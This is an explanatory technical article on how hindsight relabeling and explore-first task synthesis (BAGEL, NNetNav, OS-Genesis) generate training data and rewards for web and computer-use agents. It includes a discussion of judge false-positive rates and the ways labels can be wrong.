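# Hindsight relabeling and reverse task synthesis as a source of rewards for web and computer-use agents

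## What problem does relabeling solve for web and computer-use agents?

A web agent is a program, almost always built on a large language model, that operates websites for a person by clicking, typing and scrolling. A computer-use agent does the same with phone apps or desktop software. To train one, developers need either recordings of tasks done properly or a signal that separates success from failure, and both are hard to get for ordinary websites. Hindsight relabeling is one way around this shortage, in which the agent acts first and a language model then reads the recording and writes the request that the agent's behavior would have fulfilled. The method predates language-model agents and comes from robotics, where it is easy to tell what a failed attempt achieved. On a website, this takes judgment, which is the source of most of the method's problems.

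### What an agent sees and does

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the standard test environments for web agents, with working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. At each step the agent receives the page address, the open tabs and the content of the current page, as a screenshot, HTML or an accessibility tree, which is a shorter outline of the links, buttons and text fields with their roles and text. The agent responds with one action, such as clicking a numbered element, typing into a field, pressing a key, scrolling, switching tabs or going to another address. It then receives the updated page and chooses another action, until it stops or runs out of steps.

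The notation is much the same across the literature. An instruction $g$ is a request in ordinary language, the observation at step $t$ is $o_t$, the action is $a_t$, and a trajectory is the recording of the whole episode:

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{T-1}, o_T)$$

A policy $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, \tau_{<t}, g)$ gives the probability of each possible next action, given the current page, everything before it, and the instruction. A reward $r(g, \tau)$ scores the outcome. In the simplest case it is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. An instruction paired with a trajectory that satisfies it is a demonstration. Developers either put a few demonstrations in the model's prompt or use many for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the recorded action at every step.

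An agent with no instruction in an online shop might browse a category page or two, search for "mug", open the page of a blue mug that costs 12 dollars, and add it to the cart. This episode has a usable trajectory $\tau$ but no goal $g$, so there is no task to reward the agent for completing.

### Why a program can seldom check the result

Some test environments include a program that computes $r$. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MiniWoB++, a set of small synthetic web tasks such as ticking the right checkboxes or forwarding an email. Each task runs on a page of 160 by 210 pixels and returns +1 for success at the end of an episode and −1 otherwise. WebArena has 812 tasks on its copied sites, and its programs check site databases, page contents and the agent's answers. For a task like posting a question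 to the New York forum, the program finds the address of the latest post, confirms that it belongs to the right forum, and checks the text for the requested words. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps, and its programs inspect the state of the device, for example by querying the message database to check a text message.

These checks work because the researchers control the environment. Writing them is still slow. The WebArena team had to complete each task and study the intermediate states before they could write its check. They also deliberately avoided live websites because of CAPTCHAs and content that changes unpredictably. Rawles and colleagues point out that real apps and websites offer no explicit reward signal. For example, an outsider can't query a real shop's database to check whether an order went through.

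*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark without that access. It has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps, and only 22.3% of them had an answer stable enough to write down in advance. The rest were open-ended, had too many right answers to list, or depended on changing information such as today's flight prices. So people judged the outcomes from the screenshots and actions. Because human judging doesn't scale, the team also tried GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, as a judge, and it agreed with the human verdict 85.3% of the time.

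However, a later paper, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), reports that the WebVoyager judge has a false positive rate (the share of failed attempts it passes) of at least 45%. The rate for WebJudge, a newer alternative, is at least 22%. The WebVoyager judge's false positive rate can be consistent with its overall agreement figure, because agreement also counts successful attempts, which a lenient judge easily gets right. The paper's own verifier writes separate criteria for each task, finds the screenshots relevant to each criterion, and has a false positive rate of 1 to 8%.

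Success is hard to judge partly because it is vaguely defined. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they treat unrequested side effects as failures, so an agent that finds the right price but leaves a stray item in the cart has usually failed. The recording can also lack the necessary evidence. In one desktop task from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the agent was supposed to switch on "Do Not Disturb", but no screenshot showed whether the setting had changed. A second agent had to open the interface and run shell commands to establish that the task had failed. Shell access isn't available for checking tasks on third-party websites. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes two current options: programs that read the application's state but need checking logic for each task, and model judges that work from recorded observations but miss whatever the recording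 doesn't capture.

### Why people can't supply all the demonstrations

The other route is to have people do the tasks, which is often quick. In WebArena, five computer science graduate students attempted a sample of 170 tasks, taking 110 seconds per task on average. They failed 22% of the tasks, and half of those failures came from misreading the request, giving incomplete answers or leaving the task partly finished. So a human recording is not always a correct demonstration either.

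Most of the expense of a human demonstration comes from the work around performing the task. Somebody has to think of the task, record the correct actions and often revise the recording before it is fit for training. When the software changes, they have to collect new demonstrations, as *GUIDE* (2026) notes. *UI-Mate* (2026) still uses human recordings, but validates them, repairs damaged screenshots and adds the reasoning text that people don't produce while clicking. Firm cost figures are scarce, but *AgentSynth* (2025) estimates that OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, took about 4.4 hours of labor per task, or 8.80 to 110 dollars depending on wages, against roughly 0.60 dollars for one of its own machine-made trajectories. This comparison overstates the saving, because building a test task takes more work than recording a demonstration, but machine-made trajectories are probably still cheaper.

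The deeper problem is getting training data that covers the range of websites and their uses. In an example from *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning et al., 2024), an agent can type a date on one site but must use a pop-up calendar on another, and a model can't know which a site requires without having used it. Human demonstrations would teach it, but whoever collects them has to know in advance what users will ask for. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu et al., 2024) calls covering every use of every website a "never-ending task".

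### Writing the task first, or exploring first

In task-first data collection, a language model sees a website's landing page, sometimes with a description of an imaginary user, and writes instructions. An agent attempts them, and a checking program or a model judge discards the failures. NNetNav raises three objections to this approach.

Model-written instructions can be plausible but infeasible. "Delete the first post on r/callofdutyfans" is a normal request on a forum, but the agent's account may not have permission to do it. The instructions also stick to what the landing page shows. An instruction written from the front page of a code-hosting site would not mention Eric Bailey's contributions to the byteblaze project, because both names appear only on pages further in. Developers also have little control over how hard the tasks are, since that depends on the model and the wording of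 its prompt.

The third complaint seems the weakest, because prompts can be improved and today's models follow them far better than 2024 models did. A stronger model doesn't fix the other two. Whether a task is feasible depends on facts about the particular site and account, which general knowledge doesn't supply.

Exploration-first collection reverses the order. An exploration policy, a model or rule that picks actions without any instruction, uses the site, and a labelling model then writes an instruction for what happened. BAGEL and NNetNav both work this way (BAGEL can also start from a written task), and OS-Genesis derives its tasks from single interactions. In the mug episode, the labelling model might write "Add the blue mug to my cart". This instruction refers to a product the agent had to search for, and the task is certainly possible on the site.

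Exploring first also has drawbacks. Murty and colleagues concede in the BAGEL paper that a trajectory from free exploration may not correspond to any reasonable instruction. An agent can click around for twenty steps without doing anything a user would ask for. The *UI-Mate* developers add that automated runs lean toward tasks that current agents can already do, which is one reason they still pay people.

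### Hindsight Experience Replay

Giving a finished episode a new goal goes back to *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which addressed sparse rewards in training robot arms. When the only feedback is success or failure, a beginner that almost always fails has nothing to learn from. Web agents face the same problem, since one wrong click can ruin a booking.

They give the example of a hockey player who shoots and misses to the right of the net. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, and a learner could use that information. The procedure works as follows for a robot that pushes a box across a table.

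1. The robot receives a goal, say position A. Each goal $g$ has a test $f_g(s)$ that equals 1 if the state $s$ satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The reward at each step is 0 if the box is at the goal and −1 if it isn't.
2. The robot pushes, and the box ends up at B. Every step has earned −1.
3. A function $m$ turns the final state into a goal which that state satisfies. Here $m(s)$ is just the position of the box, so it returns B.
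4. The algorithm stores every step of the episode twice, once with goal A and the original rewards, and once with goal B and the rewards recomputed. In the second copy the last step counts as a success.
5. The robot trains on both copies. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

The episode remains a failure at A. The second copy is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot picks but not how the box moves when pushed. One episode can also yield several goals, since the box passes through other positions. Replay worked best when the goals were positions reached later in the same episode.

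With relabeling, a standard algorithm almost perfectly solved three simulated tasks, none of which it solved without relabeling. The tasks were pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and placing it. In a toy problem where the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target row, another standard algorithm handled rows of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

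### When the goal is a sentence

Only step 3 doesn't carry over to web and computer-use agents. The method assumes a function $m$ that maps every state $s$ to a goal that $s$ satisfies, so $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$ and the new goal is correct by construction. This function is trivial to define when a goal is a position. No such function exists for turning a screen into a request in English, so something else has to write the request.

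*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) was an early method in which a model learned to relabel failed episodes. Its agent moved around a small grid-world room with ten objects and received commands such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". When the agent succeeded, the final state and the command became a training pair for an instruction generator. When it failed, the generator wrote a command for the final state, and the episode went back into the training data under that command. After five million steps, the learning algorithm without relabeling succeeded only about 10% of the time. The version with the generator did nearly as well as one with a perfect scripted relabeler, although the generator's accuracy never exceeded 78%.

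The team also corrupted the scripted relabeler to test how much error the approach tolerates. Each command described an object by shade, size, color and type. With each attribute wrong half of the time, the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels, though only about 6% of those commands would have been right in every attribute. This is only partly reassuring. In that room, fewer than two attributes, on average, were enough to pick out an object, so a half-wrong command could still carry much of the useful information. The agent also kept receiving true rewards from the environment for its original commands, which an agent exploring a live shop does not. The generator also needed successes before it could start, and the team switched it on after a thousand of them.

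Large language models remove that last requirement because they can describe a recording of a web session without training on the agent's successes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spinning Straw into Gold* that labelling should also be easier than acting, because the labelling model sees what each click did and doesn't have to predict it. That is plausible, but it doesn't restore the guarantee that labels are correct. Murty and colleagues describe NNetNav's relabelled instructions as "feasible by definition", but this holds only if the label accurately describes the episode.

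A label can misdescribe what the agent did. For example, if the last pages of a recording show a 12-dollar blue mug in the cart, "Add the blue mug to my cart" is a true label. "Buy the cheapest mug" may sound like a more natural request, but the agent never checked out, and it may not have scrolled through enough search results to establish that 12 dollars was the lowest price. If the labelling model writes the second label and nothing catches it, the recording and its label enter the training data as a demonstration. The agent then learns that "buy" means stopping at the cart and "cheapest" means whichever mug it happened to open.

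## How do BAGEL and NNetNav turn exploration into demonstrations?

BAGEL and NNetNav handle incorrect labels, such as "Buy the cheapest mug", differently. BAGEL gives the label back to an agent as a new instruction, so the next attempt may do what the label describes. NNetNav checks labels while the agent is still exploring and ends the episode when a label doesn't fit what has happened so far. Shikhar Murty is the first author of both papers, and NNetNav grew out of BAGEL's limitations.

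### BAGEL's round trip

BAGEL uses one language model, Google's PaLM 2, in four roles with four different prompts.

- The exploration policy, $\pi_{\text{explore}}(a_t \mid \tau_{<t})$, acts without an instruction. Its prompt asks it to discover diverse and interesting tasks that a person might give to an agent.
- The labelling model, $p_{\text{label}}(g \mid \tau)$, receives the first page, the last page, the list of actions and a summary of what each action changed. It guesses the instruction, and its prompt requires that every action contribute to fulfilling it.
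- The instruction-following agent, $\pi_{\text{agent}}(a_t \mid \tau_{<t}, g)$, works like the exploration policy but has an instruction in its prompt.
- The filter, $s(g, \tau)$, returns 1 if the trajectory fits the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The model actually gives a score from 1 to 5, with 5 only for a perfect result, and a threshold turns this into a yes or no.

The exploration policy first produces a trajectory $\tau^0$ of at most 15 actions. BAGEL then alternates between two sampling steps:

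$$g^t \sim p_{\text{label}}(\cdot \mid \tau^t), \qquad \tau^{t+1} \sim p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid g^t)$$

After each label, the filter scores the pair $(g^t, \tau^t)$. If it returns 1, the pair becomes a demonstration and the loop ends. If it returns 0, the agent attempts $g^t$ from the start, and the labelling model describes the new attempt. After five rounds without an accepted pair, BAGEL discards the episode.

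*Building the Learning-from-Interaction Pipeline for Large Language Models* (Murty, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers both methods, includes a worked example that uses a small page with a date field.

| Round | Actions | Label | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open the calendar, Next, Prev, Next, Prev, Prev | "Change month from December to October" | Reject |
| 1 | Open the calendar, Next, Prev, Prev, click the 7th | "Change month to October 7th and submit" | Reject |
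| 2 | Open the calendar, Prev, Prev, click the 7th, click Submit | "Change month to October 7th and submit" | Accept |

The label in round 1 is wrong because the agent never clicked Submit. A method that labels each episode once could only keep or discard this pair. BAGEL used the wrong label as the next instruction, and the agent followed it, so the label correctly described the new episode. The agent also stopped clicking aimlessly between months, since the instruction didn't call for it.

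The mug episode could go the same way. An agent that starts again with "Buy the cheapest mug" might sort the results by price, choose one for 8 dollars and check out. If it gets only as far as the cart, the labelling model could relabel the attempt as "Add the cheapest mug to my cart". The two models may still not produce an instruction and trajectory that match, so the result depends on the filter.

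On MiniWoB++, the filter receives only the instruction, the first page and the last page. That is often enough for a task on a single small page. In a shop, it would have only the front page and the order confirmation to judge whether the agent bought the cheapest mug, and neither page shows what the other mugs cost.

When BAGEL starts from a written task instead, the rest of the loop is the same. Exploring first gave better results on MiniWoB++, which BAGEL attributes to a mismatch between the tasks the model imagined and the ones the pages were built for.

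### What the repeated rounds favor

The BAGEL paper includes a formula for how the rounds change the mix of trajectories. Let $p_k(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory after $k$ rounds. The labelling model turns the previous mix of trajectories into a mix of instructions, and the agent turns those instructions into new trajectories:

$$p_{k-1}(g') = \sum_{\tau'} p_{\text{label}}(g' \mid \tau')\, p_{k-1}(\tau'), \qquad p_k(\tau) = \sum_{g'} p_{\text{agent}}(\tau \mid g')\, p_{k-1}(g')$$

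Putting the first into the second gives:

$$p_k(\tau) = \sum_{\tau',\, g'} p_{k-1}(\tau')\; p_{\text{label}}(g' \mid \tau')\; p_{\text{agent}}(\tau \mid g')$$

A trajectory $\tau$ becomes more probable if the labelling model often writes some instruction $g'$ that tends to lead the agent to produce $\tau$. Wandering becomes less probable because few instructions lead an agent to wander. Action sequences that the site doesn't allow also become less probable, because every new trajectory comes from real interaction with the page.

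In a hypothetical example, 10% of the exploration episodes in the shop are purposeful. Labelling and re-attempting a wandering episode produces a purposeful one 50% of the time, and doing the same with a purposeful episode produces another purposeful one 90% of the time. The purposeful share then rises to 54%, 72% and 79% over three rounds, and levels off at 83%.

With fixed probabilities like these, the final share is the same whatever the starting share was. This helps when exploration is poor, but the rounds can also erase the variety in the exploration. Murty and colleagues want to refine trajectories without losing that variety, which the formula doesn't guarantee. In the flight-booking task, every BAGEL demonstration was for a flight in December, while the dates in the test tasks were more evenly spread. The paper attributes this to a lack of diversity in the initial trajectories. The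 loop may have contributed, since a model that tends to write "December" can do so in every round.

The formula only approximates the procedure because it leaves out the filter. A pair can leave the loop in the first round, and none stays longer than five rounds. With these rules, there is no reason to expect that the refinement usually reaches an equilibrium, although Murty's thesis describes it as continuing until it does.

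The formula also has no term for what people want. It favors tasks that the labelling model can easily describe and that the agent can already do. The second criterion limits what BAGEL can teach, because a task that the agent fails in all five rounds never becomes a demonstration.

### Using the demonstrations at test time

BAGEL stores its demonstrations and uses them as examples in the agent's prompt, rather than training a model on them. A separate model, T5-XXL, converts each instruction into a vector by averaging over its words. When a new instruction arrives at test time, BAGEL retrieves the three demonstrations whose instruction vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the new one and adds them to the prompt.

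This mostly helps the agent with facts about the interface. On the date task, the agent attempted an impossible action, such as typing into an element that doesn't accept text, 1.3 times on average without demonstrations and 0.1 times with them. Scores rose by 13 points on MiniWoB++ and about 2 on ToolQA, where agents answer questions using tools such as databases and calculators.

In this setup, the label is also the search key. If the mug recording is labeled "Buy the cheapest mug", the agent will retrieve it when a user wants to buy something cheap, and will see an example that ends at the cart. If the label were accurate, the agent would retrieve the recording mostly for users who want to add items to a cart.

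### How NNetNav explores

BAGEL ran mostly on very simple pages. On real sites, as Murty's thesis notes, the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with episode length. If every page had 50 things to click, there would be more than six million possible four-click sequences, most of which would accomplish nothing. An agent that wanders for 40 steps before anyone looks at the recording therefore wastes most of its time.

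*NNetscape Navigator* (Murty, Bahdanau and Manning, 2024), the first version of the NNetNav paper, proposed a way to stop unpromising episodes early. A complex request usually consists of smaller tasks that a person could also describe, so if the first few actions of an episode don't add up to any describable task, the episode is unlikely to turn out well. NNetNav applies this idea in the following steps, with the same model in every role.

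1. Each episode starts with a persona, a short description of a plausible user of the site. On WebArena's copy of Reddit this might be an investor who reads r/investing and r/wallstreetbets. The exploration prompt asks the model to simulate a task that this person might perform, in at least 4 and at most 40 actions. (How well personas stand in for real users is a separate question.)
2. After every action, the model compares the page before and after, and writes one or two sentences about what changed.
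3. After actions 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40, the labelling model reads all the sentences so far and guesses the instruction, $\hat g$.
4. A judge reads $\hat g$ and the same sentences, and returns 1 or 0.
5. If the judge returns 0, the episode ends there. If it returns 1, NNetNav stores the instruction with the trajectory so far, and exploration continues.

In the shop, the agent might open the kitchen category, go back, search for "mug" and open the page of the blue mug. The labelling model writes "Find a blue mug" and the judge passes it. In the next four actions the agent puts the mug in the cart, opens the cart, changes the quantity to two and updates the total. The label for all eight actions is "Add two blue mugs to my cart", which also passes. The agent then reads the privacy policy, opens a page about careers and returns to the front page. The labelling model can't write a sensible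 request for this, the judge returns 0, and the episode ends after twelve actions with two demonstrations.

Demonstrations from the same episode overlap, since each longer one contains all the actions of the shorter ones. An episode that passes every check yields ten demonstrations, so there are more demonstrations than separate explorations.

Most episodes don't get that far. In a smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in all the roles, the checks ended over 60% of WebArena episodes by the sixteenth action. On MiniWoB++, they ended 65% after four actions, mostly because those actions failed to execute. Exploration yields even less with a weak model. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, 200 episodes on each of WebArena's five sites produced 302 demonstrations, or about one for every three episodes. If every check had the same chance of passing, that chance would be less than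 one in four.

### What the checks can miss

The labelling prompt falsely states that a user gave an instruction and asks the model to guess it. The prompt gives the model no way to answer that there was no sensible task, so the model always produces an instruction, and only the judge can reject bad ones.

The judge is not well placed to do this, because it gets the same evidence as the labelling model, which is only the sentences about what changed and not the pages themselves. If one of those sentences wrongly records that the agent bought the mug, the label "Buy the blue mug" follows from it, and the judge will find that the label matches. BAGEL's filter is at least given two real pages. The judge's prompt is also fairly lenient. As in BAGEL, the underlying score runs from 1 to 5, and a 4 covers minor errors or a task that is more than 70% complete. If a 4 counts as a pass, NNetNav keeps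 some unfinished tasks.

Checking at every fourth action also has a drawback, because a natural stopping point may fall between checks. One instruction in the WebArena data is to add two new products in the shop's administration panel and then "start the process of adding a new customer". Few people would want a half-finished customer record. It seems likely that the check came while the agent was partway through the form, and that the labelling model described the task as it stood then.

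Nesting creates another problem, which appears in the thesis's example. An investor persona explores the Reddit copy, and three stages of the episode pass the judge. The first is labeled "Subscribe to the r/wallstreetbets forum and navigate to world news", and a later one is labeled "Find out how the founder of WallStreetBets' experience relates to investing". The later trajectory includes the earlier actions, so it apparently includes a subscription that isn't part of its labeled task. The judge in NNetNav gave it a 1, but the verifier that Rosset and colleagues built would presumably fail it for this side effect.

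### Actions rewritten after the fact

The explorer chose its actions without knowing the label, so they are often a roundabout way to complete the labeled task. NNetNav has a later step that removes many of these detours. This step has changed between versions of the method in a way that matters for the claim that labels are "feasible by definition".

The 2024 version kept the action but had a model write new reasoning for it, explaining why someone with this instruction would click there. This was necessary because the explorer's original reasoning referred to whatever it was pursuing at the time.

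The revised version, which Murty also presents in the thesis, replaces the action as well. For each step $i$ of a stored demonstration, the language model receives the label, the page and the history, and picks the action it would take:

$$\hat a_i \sim \pi_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid o_i, \tau_{<i}, \hat g)$$

The training example then pairs the page $o_i$ with $\hat a_i$, but the next recorded page, $o_{i+1}$, is the result of the original action $a_i$. If the two actions differ, the agent did not take $\hat a_i$ on that page in this episode.

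For "Find a blue mug", the explorer's first action was to open the kitchen category. The rewriting model would probably search for "blue mug" from the front page, which is better. The second example starts on the kitchen page, which the explorer visited but the rewritten agent would not have, and the model picks a sensible action there too. Each example is reasonable on its own, but together they don't record a single run that finds a mug. The process is like asking an expert what they would have done on every page a beginner visited, except that here the expert and the beginner are the same model with different prompts.

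This loses part of the benefit of exploration. Suppose a travel site ignores typed dates, and the explorer got past this by opening the calendar. The rewriting model is given the page before that click but not the page after it, so it may well choose to type the date. An agent trained on this example would learn the mistake that exploring the site was supposed to correct. The argument that labelling is easier than acting doesn't apply to this step, because the model is again choosing actions.

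The harm depends on how often the rewritten action differs from the original and how often the new one would have failed. Rewriting probably makes no difference for a plain click on an obvious link. It matters most on unusual interfaces, where a general model is least reliable.

NNetNav also has to add a stop action, which ends an episode on WebArena and contains the answer if the user asked a question. The explorer had no question to answer, so a model writes this action afterwards from the label and the final page. That works for "How much does the blue mug cost?" if the episode ends on the mug's page. It could fail for one of the thesis's example instructions, comparing the price of an iPhone 16 with that of an iPhone 16 Pro, because the final page may well show only one of them. In the code that Murty and colleagues published, a separate script adds the stop action and the new reasoning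 after exploration and pruning have finished. So the judge's score of 1 in the pruning loop applies to the episode as the explorer performed it, not to these additions.

### Fresh attempts in place of the explored one

The other late step is optional, but the main dataset uses it. For each label, the same large model makes two new attempts at the instruction. The judge scores both attempts and the explored trajectory, and NNetNav keeps the highest-scoring of the three, breaking ties arbitrarily. Murty calls this best-of-K sampling, with $K = 3$.

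If the judge returns only 0 or 1, a fresh attempt can tie the explored trajectory but never beat it, because the explored trajectory has already scored 1. If both fresh attempts also score 1, a random tie-break keeps the explored trajectory only a third of the time. This step can improve the data only if it compares trajectories on the finer scale from 1 to 5, or if fresh attempts are better in a way the score doesn't capture, such as being more direct.

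The advantage of a fresh attempt over the rewritten steps is that all its actions ran on the site in order. But it is ordinary task-first data with a better-informed instruction, and the only evidence that it succeeded is the judge's opinion. The site may also have changed before the attempt starts. For example, the WebArena data includes an instruction to create a forum called "Funny Stuff", and unless the site resets between attempts, that forum may already exist when the second agent starts.

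The 2024 paper has some evidence that explored trajectories are worth keeping. Murty and colleagues had the same large model attempt NNetNav's labels from scratch, then asked a GPT-4o judge to compare the results with the explored originals. The originals won 64% of the time and scored 3.52 out of 5 on average, against 2.44 for the new attempts. Agents trained on the originals also did somewhat better. The judge's comparison favors the originals because the labelling model wrote each instruction to fit the explored episode, but a gap of more than a point still suggests that the model often failed at tasks it had just done by accident. The paper describes leaving the explored actions unchanged, so the comparison supports that version better than the one that rewrites them.

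"Feasible by definition" is therefore a weaker claim than it seems. If the label is accurate, the explored episode shows that the task is possible on that site, at least for that account and at that time. But the demonstration in the training data may follow a different route, and the episode doesn't show that this route works. BAGEL has a similar gap because its accepted trajectory often comes from a second or third attempt, but its filter scores the same trajectory that is stored.

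### The 10,000 demonstrations

The NNetNav dataset has 10,272 demonstrations from 20 sites. Five are WebArena's copied sites, and the other 15 are the live sites from the WebVoyager benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model from Meta, did all the exploring, labelling and judging, and the demonstrations break down into about 100,000 single-step training examples for Llama 3.1 8B. Murty sorts them by length:

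| Actions in the demonstration | WebArena sites | Live sites |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 498 | 1,448 |
| 5 to 10 | 2,532 | 2,369 |
| 10 to 20 | 1,164 | 1,204 |
| More than 20 | 501 | 556 |
| Total | 4,695 | 5,577 |

Two thirds of the demonstrations have ten actions or fewer. The thesis calls the longest group "very hard", but length is a doubtful measure of difficulty here because a long exploratory episode may just be a short task with detours.

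To measure variety, Murty had GPT-4o group each site's instructions by intent, such as finding a recipe or checking a price. GPT-4o found an average of 21 intents per copied site and 25 per live site. Some intents are much more common than others, so the variety is about the same as having 13.5 equally common intents per copied site and 16.2 per live site.

For safety, NNetNav's exploration prompt for live sites forbids the agent to create accounts or log in, so tasks like posting a comment or changing an order come only from the WebArena copies. For Booking and Google Flights, the prompt also deliberately fixes the travel dates, telling the agent to pick 1 January 2025 as the start date and 3 January as the end date. BAGEL's flights all fell in December by accident. Murty's *Model Card for Llama8b-NNetNav-Live*, which accompanies the agent trained on the live data, dates the collection to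 December 2024 and January 2025 and warns that the agent may struggle on sites unlike the 15 it learned from.

The dataset has about 500 demonstrations per site but covers few sites. *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with about 94,000 exploration-driven trajectories across 49,000 web addresses.

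## How does OS-Genesis derive tasks from single interactions?

BAGEL and NNetNav need exploratory episodes that add up to something a person might ask for, and many episodes don't. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) needs only single actions. A program clicks on something, and GPT-4o compares the screens before and after and proposes a larger task that the click could be part of. GPT-4o then attempts that task, and a score from 1 to 5 determines how often the attempt appears in the training data. The attempt can fail because GPT-4o writes the task before anyone has completed it.

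### Collecting single steps

OS-Genesis explores environments built from AndroidWorld's emulated phone and WebArena's copied sites, the same benchmarks Sun and colleagues use to test the trained agents. A rule-based program clicks, types and scrolls through the interactive elements it finds. It calls a language model, GPT-4o, only to make up suitable content for text fields. Each action produces a triple $(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$ of the screen before, the action, and the screen after.

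Sun and colleagues describe this exploration as a systematic traversal, but the documentation of the accompanying code, OS-Copilot's *OS-Genesis*, calls it a random walk. The difference affects coverage, because a random walk mostly hits common, easily reached elements. In *HATS*, a later method, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) say that over 70% of the traces from this kind of exploration are trivial actions such as opening a menu or tapping back.

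Aimless exploration hurts OS-Genesis less than NNetNav, because the steps don't have to be related. NNetNav ended the mug episode when the agent wandered off to the privacy policy and the careers page, but OS-Genesis could still use each of those clicks as the starting point for a separate task.

### From one click to a task

GPT-4o receives the two screenshots, with a red box around the element that the program touched, and the type of action. The paper describes its job as two functions:

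$$g_{\text{low}} = f_{\text{low}}(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad g_{\text{high}} = f_{\text{high}}(g_{\text{low}})$$

The low-level instruction $g_{\text{low}}$ describes the single step, and the high-level instruction $g_{\text{high}}$ describes the larger task. In the paper's example, a click opens a dropdown menu. GPT-4o writes "click the dropdown to display options" for the step and "configure application settings" for the larger task, because people often open such a menu to change settings.

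The prompts combine both functions in one request. GPT-4o replies with the instruction for the step, an analysis of what a user could do next, and the larger task. It can therefore use both screenshots when it writes the larger task, although the formula suggests that it relies on $g_{\text{low}}$ alone.

"Configure application settings" would be a poor instruction in practice because it doesn't name a setting and nobody could tell when the agent had finished. The prompts do ask for details such as file names and times. Another instruction in the paper is more specific, telling the agent to favorite a recipe for avocado toast with egg in a recipe app. The prompt for websites also asks for creative tasks that involve finding information, reaching a page, or changing content or settings.

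### Describing an episode and extrapolating from a step

The low-level instruction is a hindsight label, like the relabeled goals in Hindsight Experience Replay. The step has already happened, so the label is true if GPT-4o describes it accurately. The high-level instruction may not be achievable, because the recorded click shows that the menu exists and which options it contains, but not that an agent can change any particular setting.

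If the program clicks "Add to Cart" on the page of a blue mug, a method that describes the episode would produce the task "Add the blue mug to my cart". OS-Genesis might instead produce "Buy the blue mug with express delivery", although the program has not checked out and the shop may not offer express delivery.

| | BAGEL | NNetNav | OS-Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the instruction | A whole episode | The episode so far | One action |
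| What the agent has already done, if the label is accurate | The task | The task | One step |
| Response to a mismatch | New attempt and new label | End the episode | Keep the instruction and the attempt, usually with a lower score |

Accounts of OS-Genesis often miss that only the single step is known to be feasible, because only that step was carried out. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "reverse synthesis" for any method that explores first and then writes tasks from observations or trajectories. *CuES* (2025), another explore-first method, cites OS-Genesis as an example of an approach whose proposals are "feasible by construction" because they come from interactions that took place.

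Still, starting from a real interaction probably makes the larger task more feasible, because GPT-4o writes it from a screen inside the app that shows real menu options and file names. This addresses the objection that task-first instructions stick to the landing page, but only partly addresses the objection that they can be impossible.

Extrapolation also avoids the detours that NNetNav has to rewrite, because GPT-4o is given the instruction before it starts and acts to complete it. The explored click is used only to suggest the task.

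The disadvantage is that OS-Genesis can't store an accidental success. Suppose an explorer happens to get through an unusual date picker that GPT-4o can't reliably operate. NNetNav can store that episode as a demonstration, but OS-Genesis can only turn one of the clicks into a task, which GPT-4o may then fail at the same date picker. Murty and colleagues found something similar when their model attempted NNetNav's labels from scratch and did worse than the original explored episodes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the ability of the model attempting the tasks limits how many successful trajectories they can collect.

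### One success and one failure

If an agent clicks a dropdown menu in the corner of a notes app, GPT-4o can turn that click into the instruction "click the dropdown to display options" and a specific larger task, "Change the app's settings to use the dark theme".

In the first version of the app, the attempt goes as follows.

1. GPT-4o opens the dropdown and taps "Settings".
2. It taps "Appearance", which opens a page with the choices "Light" and "Dark".
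3. It taps "Dark", and the screen changes color.
4. It declares the task finished.

The trajectory satisfies the instruction with no wasted actions, so it should score 5. It is also longer than the one-click exploration that led to it.

In the second version, the app follows the phone's theme, and its settings page has no "Appearance" option. GPT-4o opens the dropdown, taps "Settings", then scrolls to the bottom, back up and down again until it runs out of steps. Its first two actions are sensible, but the task is impossible within the app.

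BAGEL's labelling model might describe this attempt as "Open the app's settings", which is accurate and might pass the filter after another round. OS-Genesis keeps the recording paired with the instruction to use the dark theme and relies on the reward model to reduce its influence on training.

### The trajectory reward model

The trajectory reward model is GPT-4o with a grading prompt. Sun and colleagues don't train it, and GPT-4o also writes the tasks and attempts them. It receives the following information:

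- the high-level instruction
- the low-level steps, as text that gives the agent's reasoning and actions
- the last three screens of the trajectory

It grades on two criteria. Completion is whether the agent did what the instruction asked, including every necessary interaction. Coherence is whether the steps follow a logical order toward the goal, without redundant or irrelevant actions. GPT-4o combines the two into one whole number:

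| Score | Meaning in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 5 | Completed perfectly, with no noticeable redundancy |
| 4 | Mostly completed, or completed inefficiently |
| 3 | Partly completed, or ended in a loop or an error |
| 2 | Few useful actions, and an early departure from the goal |
| 1 | Failed completely, or the task was inaccessible |

Because one number covers both criteria, it doesn't show whether the agent satisfied the instruction. An agent that bought the right mug after several detours and one that stopped just before paying could both get a 4. GPT-4o is also prompted to consider raising the score of a complex task if the agent made "valuable attempts" without finishing it.

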